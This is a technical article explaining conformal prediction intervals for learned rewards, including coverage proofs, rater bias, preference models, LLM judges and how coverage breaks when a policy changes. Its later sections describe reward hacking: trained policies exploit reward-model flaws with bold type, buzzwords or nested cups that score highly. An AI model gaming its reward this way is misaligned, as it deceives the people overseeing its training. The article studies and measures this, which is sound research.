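# Conformal prediction intervals for learned rewards when the policy changes

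## What does a conformal interval around a predicted reward guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bars on a model's predictions. It gives a range instead of a single guess, together with a probability that the right answer lies inside. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version in 1998. The method is appealing because it needs few assumptions. The model can be of any kind, accurate or not, and its errors can follow any distribution. Such error bars could help in reinforcement learning with learned rewards.

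In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, a rule (possibly random) for choosing actions. One run of the policy is an episode, such as a robot arm's attempt to stack four cups or a language model's response to a prompt. Training needs a reward, a number for how well the episode went, and for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for it. Experts can score episodes, but they are slow and expensive. So developers ask an expert to label a few episodes, fit a reward predictor to those labels, and use it to score thousands of unlabeled episodes. They then train a policy on the predicted rewards.

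The predictor outputs a single number, which doesn't show whether the prediction is a confident judgment or a guess. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords scores 20, and the reward model gives no sign that the long answer is unfamiliar. A conformal interval expresses the uncertainty as a range, such as 7.2 ± 1.5, and attaches a probability to it.

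That probability holds only if the episodes the predictor scores resemble those used to measure its errors. In practice, this means the same policy (the calibration policy) produced both. Training a new policy on the predicted rewards breaks this condition. The guarantee described below assumes the condition holds.

### The procedure

The commonly used version is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It applies to predicted rewards as follows.

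1. Divide the labeled episodes at random into two parts. Fit the reward predictor on one part. The other part, m episodes, is the calibration set, and the predictor never trains on it.
2. For each calibration episode compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the label disagrees with the prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |label − prediction|.
3. Pick a tolerated miss rate α, for example 0.1 for 90 percent intervals. Sort the m scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
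4. For a new episode, report the interval from prediction − q to prediction + q.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and the calibration set has 50 episodes. At the 90 percent level, 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to k = 46. If the 46th smallest error is 1.5, an unlabeled episode with a predicted reward of 7.2 gets the interval from 5.7 to 8.7. An episode with a predicted reward of 9.4 gets the interval from 7.9 to 10.9, and the upper end can be lowered to 10 without reducing coverage, because no label lies above 10.

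If the expert gives only whole numbers, the only possible scores in the interval from 5.7 to 8.7 are 6, 7 and 8. The same mismatch between continuous intervals and integer labels arises when the scorer is an AI model. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) puts conformal intervals around the scores of vision-language models acting as judges, and adjusts the ends of the intervals for integer scales.

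Calibration episodes need to stay out of training because a flexible predictor makes smaller errors on its training labels than on new ones, and a q computed from those errors would be too small. The coverage guarantee also no longer holds if the developers fit two predictors, compare them on the calibration episodes, and keep the one with the smaller average error, a case that Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise. The chosen predictor's calibration errors are small partly by luck, so the comparison needs a separate set of labels.

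### Why the interval contains the label

The proof needs only one property, exchangeability. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. If a developer randomly picks episodes to label from a log of 5,000, the labeled episodes and a randomly chosen unlabeled one are exchangeable, whatever the log contains. They are not exchangeable if the developer instead picks the most interesting episodes to label.

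Suppose the 50 calibration episodes and one new episode are exchangeable. Let S₁ to S₅₀ be the calibration scores and S₅₁ the score of the new episode, which is the error we would find in the predictor's output if the expert scored that episode. S₅₁ is unknown because the new episode has no label. The predictor was fixed before calibration, so all 51 scores come from applying the same function to exchangeable episodes, which makes the scores exchangeable too.

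The new label lies inside the interval exactly when S₅₁ ≤ q, that is, when S₅₁ is no larger than the 46th smallest of the other fifty. Leave ties aside for a moment. S₅₁ meets this condition exactly when at most 45 calibration scores lie below it, or in other words when it ranks 46th or lower among all 51 scores, counting from the smallest. Under exchangeability each of the 51 ranks is equally likely for S₅₁, since no position in the list is special. The probability of coverage is therefore

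P(label in interval) = 46/51 ≈ 0.902.

For general m, the same count gives a coverage of k/(m + 1). *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the same value. Because k is rounded up, the coverage is at least 1 − α. Rounding adds less than one rank, so the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) state both limits in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*. With 50 labels, the limits are 0.90 and about 0.92, so the interval is not overly cautious.

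The count also explains the m + 1. The new score is ranked together with the 50 errors, so it has 51 possible positions. Using the 45th smallest error would therefore give coverage of only 45/51, or about 88 percent, even though 45 is 90 percent of 50.

The proof uses exchangeability only to show that every rank is equally likely, and the rest is counting. If the policy has drifted toward episodes on which the predictor makes large errors, S₅₁ is more likely to have a high rank, and coverage can fall below 46/51. The proof does not require a good predictor. With exchangeable episodes, a predictor that outputs 5 every time still gets 90 percent coverage, but its q is so large that the intervals are of little use.

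Ties are common with whole-number rewards, since many errors may equal exactly 1, but they do not weaken the guarantee. As the proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows, one can imagine breaking ties at random, which makes every rank equally likely again. The interval contains every label whose score ranks k-th or lower, and possibly others whose scores tie with q, so ties can only raise coverage. They raise it by at most the size of the largest group of tied scores divided by m + 1. With groups of no more than three among the 51 scores, coverage lies between 46/51 and 49/51.

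The probability in this proof is an average over two sources of chance, the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the new episode. Coverage in this averaged sense is marginal coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new episode, Y its label and C(X) the interval. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that the same inequality holds for each given episode, or each given kind of episode:

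P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is weaker than conditional coverage. For example, intervals that always contain the label for 90 percent of episodes and never for the other 10 percent have 90 percent marginal coverage but lack conditional coverage. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) cites earlier work showing that exact conditional coverage cannot be achieved in finite samples without further assumptions.

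### What happens with few labels

Expert labels are scarce here, so m may be small. The guarantee holds for every m, but if m is so small that k is larger than m, there is no k-th smallest error. The convention is then to set q to infinity, which makes the interval the whole reward scale and the guarantee uninformative.

A finite interval requires (m + 1)(1 − α) ≤ m, or equivalently m ≥ (1 − α)/α. This requires at least 9 calibration labels for 90 percent intervals, 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent. At the minimum, q is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single badly misjudged episode sets the width of every interval. A developer with 50 labels cannot get finite 99 percent intervals. Setting q to the largest of the 50 errors guarantees 50/51 coverage, or about 98 percent, and no rule that only ranks past errors can guarantee more with a finite interval.

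A second limit is that the guarantee averages over calibration sets. A developer has one calibration set and uses its q for every unlabeled episode. If that set happens to contain unusually easy episodes, q is too small, and the developer's coverage across the new episodes is lower than the 90.2 percent average over repeated draws of the calibration set.

If episodes are independent and errors have no ties, we can calculate the distribution of that number exactly. Let F(t) be the probability that a fresh episode has an error of at most t. Once the calibration set is fixed, the coverage is F(q). Applying F to the 50 calibration errors gives 50 independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors, and F(q) is the 46th smallest. The k-th smallest of m independent uniform draws follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution, so the coverage follows Beta(46, 5), with mean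 46/51 ≈ 0.902 and standard deviation about 0.04.

The table gives the same calculation for three sizes of calibration set at the 90 percent level.

| Calibration labels | k | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 23% |
| 50 | 46 | 0.902 | 0.041 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.900 | 0.009 | under 0.01% |

About one in nine calibration sets of 50 points produces "90 percent" intervals that miss more than 15 percent of the labels, and the developer can't tell from the procedure that this has happened. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88 and 92 percent. That number is sensible for image classification, but it often exceeds the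 whole labeling budget when an expert has to watch and score each episode.

Developers who cannot collect more labels can make coverage more reliable by accepting wider intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to run the procedure at a stricter level, so that coverage reaches 1 − α for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. With 50 labels, using the 46th smallest error gives true coverage of at least 90 percent for only 57 percent of calibration sets. Raising that 57 percent to at least 90 percent requires the 49th smallest error, because the 48th falls just short. This change makes the intervals much wider if the three or four worst predictions in the calibration set are far off.

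This refinement needs independent draws, while the basic guarantee needs only exchangeability. With independent draws, the distribution of the calibration errors approaches the true distribution of errors as their number grows, which the refinement requires. With data that are only exchangeable, it may not, because a hidden common factor could shift all of them together.

### Lower bounds

When a policy is being trained, overestimating a reward is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the predictor scores highly. A one-sided lower bound on the true reward allots the whole allowed miss rate to overestimates, whereas a two-sided interval allots part of it to the less harmful underestimates.

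A lower bound on the label requires changing only the score, from the absolute error to the signed error, prediction − label, which is large when the prediction is much too high. If q is the k-th smallest of these signed errors, then the label is at least prediction − q with probability at least 1 − α, by the same rank argument.

Suppose that in the example with 50 labels the 46th smallest signed error is 1.1. For a predicted reward of 7.2, the one-sided lower bound on the label is then 6.1, whereas the two-sided interval began at 5.7. The one-sided bound is never looser at the same level, because a signed error never exceeds its absolute value. If the predictor usually underestimates the label, q may even be negative, which puts the bound above the prediction. The lower end of the two-sided interval is also a valid lower bound, but it is more cautious than its stated level. When overestimates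 and underestimates are about equally common and equally large, the label lies above 5.7 in roughly 95 percent of cases.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses a one-sided procedure for process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. The procedure starts with an estimated low quantile of the label instead of a point prediction, measures how far that quantile overshoots the labels in the calibration set, and lowers it accordingly.

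### Intervals of varying width

An interval of ±1.5 for every episode is crude, because some episodes are much harder to judge than others. A useful interval would be narrow for easy episodes and wide for hard ones. The proof leaves the choice of score open, so we can choose one that makes the width vary in this way.

One way is to divide each error by an estimate of the typical error size for that kind of episode. The score becomes |label − prediction| / u(x), where u(x) is the estimate for episode x, and the interval becomes prediction ± q·u(x). The estimate can come from disagreement within an ensemble of predictors, or from a second model trained to predict the size of the first one's errors, as long as the estimate does not use the calibration labels. If q, the 46th smallest score, is 2, a routine episode with u = 0.4 gets ±0.8 and a confusing one with u = 1.5 gets ±3.

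*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano et al., 2019) starts with a model that predicts two quantiles of each episode's label instead of a single value. For 90 percent intervals, these are the 5 percent and 95 percent quantiles. Changing the loss function in training produces such a model. For the 95 percent quantile, the loss for a guess that is too low is 19 times the loss for a guess that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is smallest when the guess is the value that the label exceeds only 5 percent of the time.

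If the two fitted quantiles were exact, the stretch between them would already be a 90 percent interval. They are not exact, so calibration corrects them. With l(x) for the lower quantile and h(x) for the upper, the score of a calibration episode is

max{ l(x) − label, label − h(x) },

which is the distance from the label to the stretch, positive if the label lies outside and negative if it lies inside. The k-th smallest score is q, and the interval runs from l(x) − q to h(x) + q. Quantiles that were too close together give a positive q, and the interval grows at both ends. Quantiles that were too far apart give a negative q, and it shrinks. If q = 0.3, an episode with quantiles 5.9 and 8.1 gets the interval from 5.6 to 8.4, and one with quantiles 2.0 and 8.5 gets 1.7 to 8.8. Neither interval has to be symmetric around a central guess, which suits a scale with a floor and a ceiling.

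Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression to dividing by an estimated spread when both are possible, because the spread isn't directly related to the quantiles of the label. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found on simulated and real data that Romano and colleagues' quantile method typically gives tighter intervals than another from the same year.

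Pan and colleagues build a variant of this idea into a reward model for language models. For each response, their model outputs a set of quantiles evenly spaced in probability. The score of a calibration response is the smallest k for which the shortest interval spanning k neighboring quantiles contains the label. Calibration picks one k for all responses, so the interval is wider where the quantiles are farther apart. The proof of marginal coverage again uses the rank argument, and it assumes that responses from the policy in training are exchangeable with the calibration data. This assumption is in tension with the paper's own premise that training moves the policy toward responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

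All of these intervals have the same marginal guarantee, whatever score they use. The score changes how informative the intervals are. If the spread estimate is pure noise, the intervals still have 90 percent coverage, but their widths don't indicate which predictions are more uncertain.

### Episodes, not time steps

Many tasks give a reward at every time step, so an expert who scores 50 episodes of 200 steps each produces 10,000 labels. These labels don't remove the small-sample problems, because the steps are not exchangeable and so can't be treated as 10,000 calibration points. Steps from the same episode share a starting position, a camera angle and a chain of consequences, so their errors are similar. Permuting steps across episodes would break up these similar errors and change the joint distribution, but permuting whole episodes would not.

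Suppose, as an extreme case, that the predictor's error is constant within each episode and that there are 5 labeled episodes of 200 steps. Counting steps gives m = 1,000 and k = 901. The 901st smallest error belongs to the worst of the five episodes, so q is the largest of five independent errors, and a step from a sixth episode has an error within q with probability 5/6. The developer expects 90 percent coverage but gets about 83 percent. Counting episodes would have shown that five labels are too few for any finite interval at the 90 percent level. With 50 episodes, average coverage is about right in this case, but a developer who counts 10,000 steps would calculate the standard deviation of coverage as 0.003 when it is actually 0.04.

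Real errors within an episode are less than perfectly correlated, so the true count lies somewhere between the two counts, depending on a correlation that nobody knows in advance. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that coverage for dependent data is at least 1 − α minus three error terms, two for the calibration data and one for the test data. Using this guarantee requires assumptions that keep those terms small, which removes part of the method's appeal.

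It is simpler to compute one score per episode. If the reward is the total over the episode, the score is the error in that total. If a developer wants an interval for every step, the score can be the largest step error in the episode, and the resulting band contains all the step labels of a new episode at once with probability 1 − α. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a related method for robot control. It notes that the standard method needs adapting for time series, and it bounds whole trajectories with a score whose weights are tuned to make the bounds tighter.

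With language models, the episode is a single response, but the same problem arises among responses to the same prompt, because they share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard to judge. If the calibration set contains 10 responses to each of 5 prompts, and the new response answers a new prompt, there are only 5 exchangeable units. That is too few for a 90 percent interval, even though the developer has 50 labels.

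## Does the interval cover the true reward or only a rater's label?

A developer who puts an interval around a predicted reward usually wants to know how good the episode was. The coverage guarantee is about the number a rater would write down, which can differ from that. Suppose a language model answers a question about a drug dose. One rater gives the answer 8 out of 10. The average over all the raters who might have scored it is 7.4. The developer cares about accuracy, and a pharmacist who checked every figure would find that the answer deserves a 5. We can write the label as

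Y = v(x) + b(x) + ε,

where v(x) is the intended quality (5), b(x) is a bias that the raters share (2.4), and ε is one rater's personal deviation (0.6), which averages to zero over raters. The average label, or expected reward, is μ(x) = v(x) + b(x).

The coverage proof ranks the prediction error on a new label among the errors on the calibration labels, so its conclusion applies only to the label Y. A bias that all raters share goes undetected. Suppose every rater adds two points for a confident tone. The predictor learns the two points from its training labels, and the calibration labels contain them too, so they cancel when we subtract the prediction from the label. If q is 1.5, a confident answer of quality 5 gets a prediction of about 7 and an interval from about 5.5 to 8.5. The interval contains the label about as often as promised, but the quality lies below it. More labels from the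 same raters would not reveal the problem, because they would have the same bias. The developer would need some other measurement, such as the pharmacist's check.

Personal deviations, by contrast, widen the interval. If a predictor outputs μ(x) exactly and ε is normal with standard deviation 1, the 90 percent interval is still about μ(x) ± 1.64. An interval for the label is therefore often wide enough to contain the average label too, but not always. If 95 percent of raters answer yes (coded as 1) to every item, the set {1} contains the label 95 percent of the time but never contains the average label, 0.95.

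### Intervals for the average label

An interval for μ(x) that needs no additional assumptions would be better. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied this for yes/no labels. Let π(x) be the probability that a rater says yes to x, which is the average label if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Barber considers intervals that contain π(X) for a new input X with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of the data. She proves that any such interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α, provided no single input has positive probability.

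Two different situations can produce data that look exactly alike if each response appears once and has one label. In the first, raters split evenly on every response, so π(x), the share who would say yes, is 0.5 everywhere. In the second, all raters agree on each response, but a coin flip decided in advance which responses get a yes, so π(x) is always 0 or 1. A procedure that is valid in both situations has to produce the same intervals in both, so its intervals must reach 0 or 1 even when π(x) is 0.5.

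This limits how short the intervals can be on average. If π(x) equals t for every input, with t between α and 1/2, the average length is at least 1 − α/(2t). For α = 0.1, that minimum is 0.9 when raters split evenly and 0.75 when a fifth of them say yes, on a scale of length 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of labels, so collecting more would not lower it. Barber also constructs a procedure whose length approaches the bound as the sample grows, if π(x) can be estimated consistently.

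The formula does not apply to scores from 0 to 10. As Barber points out, if every label were 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an interval for the average could have zero width. But the two-worlds argument still applies to noisy scores. With one label per episode, scores that vary among raters look the same as scores that are fixed for each episode but vary unpredictably between episodes. An assumption-free interval for the average score must therefore also be a valid interval for the label.

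### Several raters per episode

Repeated labels distinguish the two cases, because two raters of the same response disagree half the time in one and never in the other. If K independent raters score each calibration episode and the developer calibrates on the mean of their labels, the interval covers the mean of K labels for a new episode. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the personal part from σ to σ/√K but doesn't reduce the shared bias. With σ = 1.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.87 for three raters and 0.5 for nine.

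Hoeffding's inequality can be used to extend an interval for the mean of K raters to the mean of all raters, μ(x). It limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. On a scale from 0 to 10, the mean of K labels lies within 10·√(ln(2/δ)/(2K)) of μ(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. Widening the interval by that margin at both ends makes it cover μ(x) with probability at least 1 − α − δ. For δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.5 points with nine raters, and reducing it to one point takes 185 raters per episode. If the developer assumes that individual raters' deviations from μ(x) are normal with a standard deviation of 1.5, nine raters are enough for a one-point margin.

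Labeling each episode several times also leaves fewer episodes for calibration. With 50 labels at three per episode, there are 16 calibration episodes, so q at the 90 percent level is the largest of the 16 errors. At six per episode, there are only eight, too few for a finite 90 percent interval.

### Yes/no labels and pairwise preferences

Many reward models for language models learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses and picks one. The outcome is 1 if the rater prefers response B and 0 if the rater prefers A. A prediction set for this outcome is {0}, {1}, {0, 1} or, occasionally, empty.

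Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer B in every pair, and the predictor correctly gives B a probability of 0.7. Let the nonconformity score be 1 minus the predicted probability of the observed outcome, so it is 0.3 when the rater sides with the majority and 0.7 otherwise. About 30 percent of the calibration scores equal 0.7, so the threshold for 90 percent coverage is almost certainly 0.7. Both outcomes meet that threshold for every new pair, so every prediction set is {0, 1} even though the predictor is perfect. Choosing sets at random helps a little, because the procedure could output {1} for a third of the pairs and still reach 90 percent coverage, since 2/3 + (1/3)(0.7) = 0.9. Barber concludes that predicting the label is not a meaningful goal when binary labels are this noisy, and that it would be better to estimate the underlying probability. The length bound shows that this probability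 can't be estimated precisely without assumptions.

### From preferences to hidden rewards

LatentCP, the method in *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026), gives a usable interval under one added assumption, that we have a forward model. This is a formula that gives the distribution of the label for each possible value of a hidden parameter θ. Here θ is the reward, or the difference between two rewards. Nobody has to observe θ, even in the calibration set, or know how it varies across episodes.

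1. Choose a miss rate γ smaller than the target α, without looking at the calibration labels, and build the ordinary conformal set C(x) for the label at level 1 − γ.
2. For each candidate θ, use the forward model to compute p(θ, x), the probability that a label generated from θ falls in C(x).
3. Keep every θ for which p(θ, x) ≥ 1 − γ/α.

The guarantee follows from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with mean m exceeds a number c with probability at most m/c. Let R = 1 − p(θ, x), evaluated at the true θ of a new episode. R is the chance that the label misses the set, given that episode and the calibration data. Averaged over both, it is the overall miss rate of the conformal set, so its mean is at most γ. The method discards the true θ only if R > γ/α, and Markov's inequality gives

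P(true θ discarded) ≤ γ / (γ/α) = α.

For numerical scores, the forward model might be that labels are normally distributed around the expected reward θ with standard deviation 1. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the method keeps each θ for which at least 80 percent of labels would fall in the label's 98 percent interval. If that interval runs from 4 to 9, the method keeps values of θ from about 4.84 to 8.16. The interval for the expected reward is narrower than the label's because the forward model attributes part of the spread to rater noise.

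In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, LatentCP reached its 90 percent target in every setting. Methods that estimate a hidden value for each label and then treat the estimates as data often fell short, for example when the label depended only on θ², so that θ and −θ were indistinguishable. LatentCP keeps both values in such cases, which makes its sets larger.

### The Bradley-Terry case

For comparisons, the usual forward model is the Bradley-Terry model. If g is the reward of B minus the reward of A, a rater prefers B with probability

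P(B preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies LatentCP to this model and uses the resulting sets to train a language model cautiously. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the method again keeps every g that gives the conformal set a probability of at least 0.8.

- If the set is {1}, the preference probability must be at least 0.8, so g ≥ log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.
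- If the set is {0}, the same calculation gives g ≤ −1.39.
- If the set is {0, 1}, every g gives it probability 1, so the method keeps all of them and we learn nothing.

Liu and colleagues treat an empty set the same way as {0, 1}. The general threshold is log((α − γ)/γ). This threshold bounds the gap on only one side, so a set {1} could mean a gap of 1.4 or 10.

One-outcome sets will be rare if raters often disagree. If 80 percent of raters prefer B in every pair, each one-outcome set misses at least 20 percent of the time, so a procedure with 98 percent coverage can give such sets to at most a tenth of the pairs. The 90 percent guarantee is also an average over all pairs, including those whose sets keep every value of g and so never miss. If one pair in five gets a one-outcome set, half of those sets could exclude the true gap without violating the guarantee.

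### What the preference model costs

The guarantee now depends on the forward model being right. For any single pair, the Bradley-Terry model can't be wrong, because every preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward gap g. But it can be wrong when the developer takes g to be the difference in quality. If raters share a preference for long answers, that preference shifts g, so LatentCP can recover the reward gap that their choices imply but can't remove their bias.

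Liu and colleagues show how such errors enter the bound. Let d be the average absolute difference between the actual preference probability and the one the model computes from the true reward gap. The mean of R can then be as large as γ + d, and Markov's inequality gives

P(true gap discarded) ≤ α(1 + d/γ).

At γ = 0.02, an average error of two percentage points doubles the bound from 10 to 20 percent. If a bias toward length shifts preferences by ten points on average, the bound rises to 60 percent. A larger γ makes the method less sensitive to such errors, but a one-outcome set then implies less about the gap, as the table shows for α = 0.1.

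| γ | Calibration labels needed | Gap implied by {1} | Error bound if d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | at least 2.20 | 30% |
| 0.02 | 49 | at least 1.39 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 19 | at least 0 | 14% |

Differences between raters are one source of such errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models these differences by multiplying the reward gap by a scale that depends on the rater. A gap of 1.39 gives a preference probability of 0.8 for a rater with a scale of 1, but only 0.67 for a careless rater with a scale of 0.5. The method estimates the rewards and scales together and derives confidence intervals for the expected reward without conformal prediction, but it assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, and its intervals are only approximately valid, in large samples.

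### Language-model judges

Several recent studies put conformal intervals around the scores of language-model judges, using human scores as labels. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods. They predicted human scores on a scale of 1 to 5 from the probabilities that the judge assigned to each possible rating. For 1,600 summaries, the label was the mean of three raters' scores. They randomly split the data in half for calibration and testing, and repeated this 30 times with a coverage target of 90 percent.

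With GPT-4o mini as the judge, conformalized quantile regression covered 91 to 94 percent of the labels. The average interval width was 1.15 for factual consistency, 1.44 for fluency, 2.09 for relevance and 2.87 for coherence, on a scale of length 4. On four reasoning datasets of about 200 examples each, the same method gave widths from 3.04 to 3.82, close to the whole scale. Some other methods gave narrower intervals on these datasets but fell far short of the target coverage, and one covered only 69 to 79 percent of the labels. Small samples alone can't explain the shortfall, because the marginal guarantee holds at any sample size, so some step in those methods probably violates the conditions of the proof.

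Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four judges on 240 summaries from the same benchmark, with the rounded mean of three human scores as the label. Coverage was 93 to 100 percent at a 90 percent target. The average prediction set held about 3 of the 5 possible scores for relevance, 3.0 to 4.5 for coherence, and 4.5 to 5.0 for fluency and consistency. Gupta and Kumar take the large sets as evidence that the judges can't grade fluency and consistency reliably. Yet Sheng and colleagues got their narrowest intervals on these two criteria, with one of the same judges. The results probably differ because Gupta and Kumar measured errors from the judge's raw score, so a judge that is consistently harsher than the raters gets large errors even when the human scores are easy to predict. Sheng and colleagues first fitted a model that could correct such an offset.

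Gupta and Kumar also propose using the size of the set as a warning sign for individual summaries. They report a correlation of 0.58 between size and error over all judges and criteria, but the correlation within single criteria is only −0.01 to 0.34. Their method uses one q for all summaries with a given judge and criterion, so the size varies only when the ends of the scale cut a set short, which depends only on the judge's score.

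Judges of images and text do no better. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, the best-calibrated method reached 90.0 percent coverage with an average interval width of 3.05 on a scale with a range of 4, and three other methods gave intervals that spanned nearly the full range. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several judges. The judges in the three studies with reported widths are small or mid-sized models from 2024 and early 2025, and a stronger judge might predict human scores more closely. Even a perfect predictor of the average label would need intervals wide enough to cover the disagreement among raters.

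## Why does coverage fail once the policy changes?

Training the policy breaks the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee requires. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes the same problem in robot control, where a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next because the distribution of trajectories changes. How much coverage the intervals lose depends on how often the new policy produces episodes that the model predicts poorly.

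### What a new policy changes

An episode begins with a starting situation s, such as a prompt or the positions of four cups on a table. The policy then produces a response or a series of actions, a. Finally, an expert gives the episode a label, Y. The probability of a labeled episode is the product of three factors:

P(s, a, Y) = P(s) × π(a | s) × P(Y | s, a).

Training changes only the middle factor, the policy π. The prompts still come from the same pool, and an expert would score a given response to a given prompt as before. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this factorization for pairs of responses. It divides the probability of a labeled pair under the new policy by its probability under the old one, which cancels the first and last factors and leaves a ratio that depends only on the two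 policies. In a robot task, the product also has factors for how each action changes the world, and these cancel too.

A policy change causes covariate shift, which means that it changes how often each input occurs but not the distribution of the label given the input. This is a mild kind of shift because the predictor is as accurate on any given episode as it was before.

A new policy causes pure covariate shift only if the predictor's input includes everything that affects the label. Suppose the predictor scores the cup-stacking robot from the last frame of an overhead camera. From above, four stacked cups look like four cups nested inside one another. Under the calibration policy, nearly all such frames show real stacks, so the expert's average label for them is about 9. The new policy also has a side camera, and it learns to nest the cups because nesting is easier and earns the same predicted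 reward. The frames look the same as before, but their average label drops to 2. The label distribution given the predictor's input has changed, even though the expert still applies the same standards.

New prompts change the first factor, P(s). If a developer calibrates on easy arithmetic problems and then trains on hard ones, the shift may still be covariate shift, but the developer can no longer measure its full size by comparing the two policies.

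Raters can change the last factor. An expert may give a bulleted answer an 8 at first and a 6 after reading five hundred more like it. Another expert may have different standards from the start. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask a person to stop a simulated flight as soon as it looks unsafe. They note that people tolerate different speeds from a nearby quadcopter. A new observer would label the same flights differently, and coverage could fail even if the policy stayed the same.

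### Ordinary and exploiting episodes

Under pure covariate shift, the coverage for each kind of episode stays fixed, and overall coverage is an average weighted by how often each kind occurs. Suppose an interval covers the label for 94 percent of ordinary episodes, but for only 14 percent of episodes that exploit a flaw in the predictor, such as a weakness for bold type. If 5 percent of the calibration policy's episodes exploit the flaw, overall coverage is

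0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90,

just as the developer intended. If the new policy exploits the flaw in half of its episodes, coverage is 0.50 × 0.94 + 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.54. Each additional percentage point of exploiting episodes costs 0.8 points of coverage.

This is hard to predict from the calibration set, because a set of 50 episodes contains only two or three exploiting ones on average, and about one set in 13 contains none.

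Optimization raises the share of exploiting episodes because their predicted reward is too high. The simplest form is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose 5% of responses are exploiting and these always score higher than ordinary ones. Best-of-n then returns an exploiting response whenever at least one of the n draws is exploiting, which has probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

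| n | Chosen responses that exploit the flaw | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 19% | 79% |
| 16 | 56% | 49% |
| 64 | 96% | 17% |

Real responses don't divide so neatly into two kinds, but some evidence supports this picture. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the responses of four language models before and after reinforcement learning, across 15 datasets. In the reward model's internal representation, the trained models' normal responses stayed close to the initial models' responses, while responses that exploited the reward model's flaws lay far away.

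Miao and colleagues measure how severe the exploitation is by the share of responses that are such outliers. They fit a normal distribution to the initial model's responses and flag any response so far out that the probability of one at least as extreme is below 1 percent. If the distribution fits, about 1 percent of the initial responses get flagged, so a share of 20 percent after training would be a clear sign of drift. A developer can compute this share without labels, but an expert still has to score some of the outliers to find out how often the intervals miss among them.

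### A bound on the loss

We can use total variation distance to bound the loss of coverage without knowing which episodes the predictor misjudges. The total variation distance between two distributions, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

Once the calibration set is fixed, "the interval contains the label" is an event, defined by the new episode and its label. Its probability under the new policy can therefore be at most d_TV lower than under the calibration policy. Averaging over calibration sets gives

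P_new(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − d_TV.

Under pure covariate shift, d_TV is the distance between the two distributions of episodes, because the distribution of labels given an episode is the same in both cases. The bound holds even if the calibration labels influenced the new policy, as long as we also average the distance over calibration sets.

In the two-kinds example, the share of exploiting episodes rises from 5 to 50 percent. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.45 and the bound guarantees 45 percent coverage. Actual coverage is 54 percent. The bound is lower because it allows for the worst case, in which the interval covers every episode that becomes rarer and misses every episode that becomes more common.

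In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) prove a slightly looser version of this bound and compare it with measurements. Their conformal sets contain candidate answers to a problem instead of rewards, but rely on the same rank argument. They trained and calibrated a language model on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, with a coverage target of 88 percent. They then used the same thresholds on other problems.

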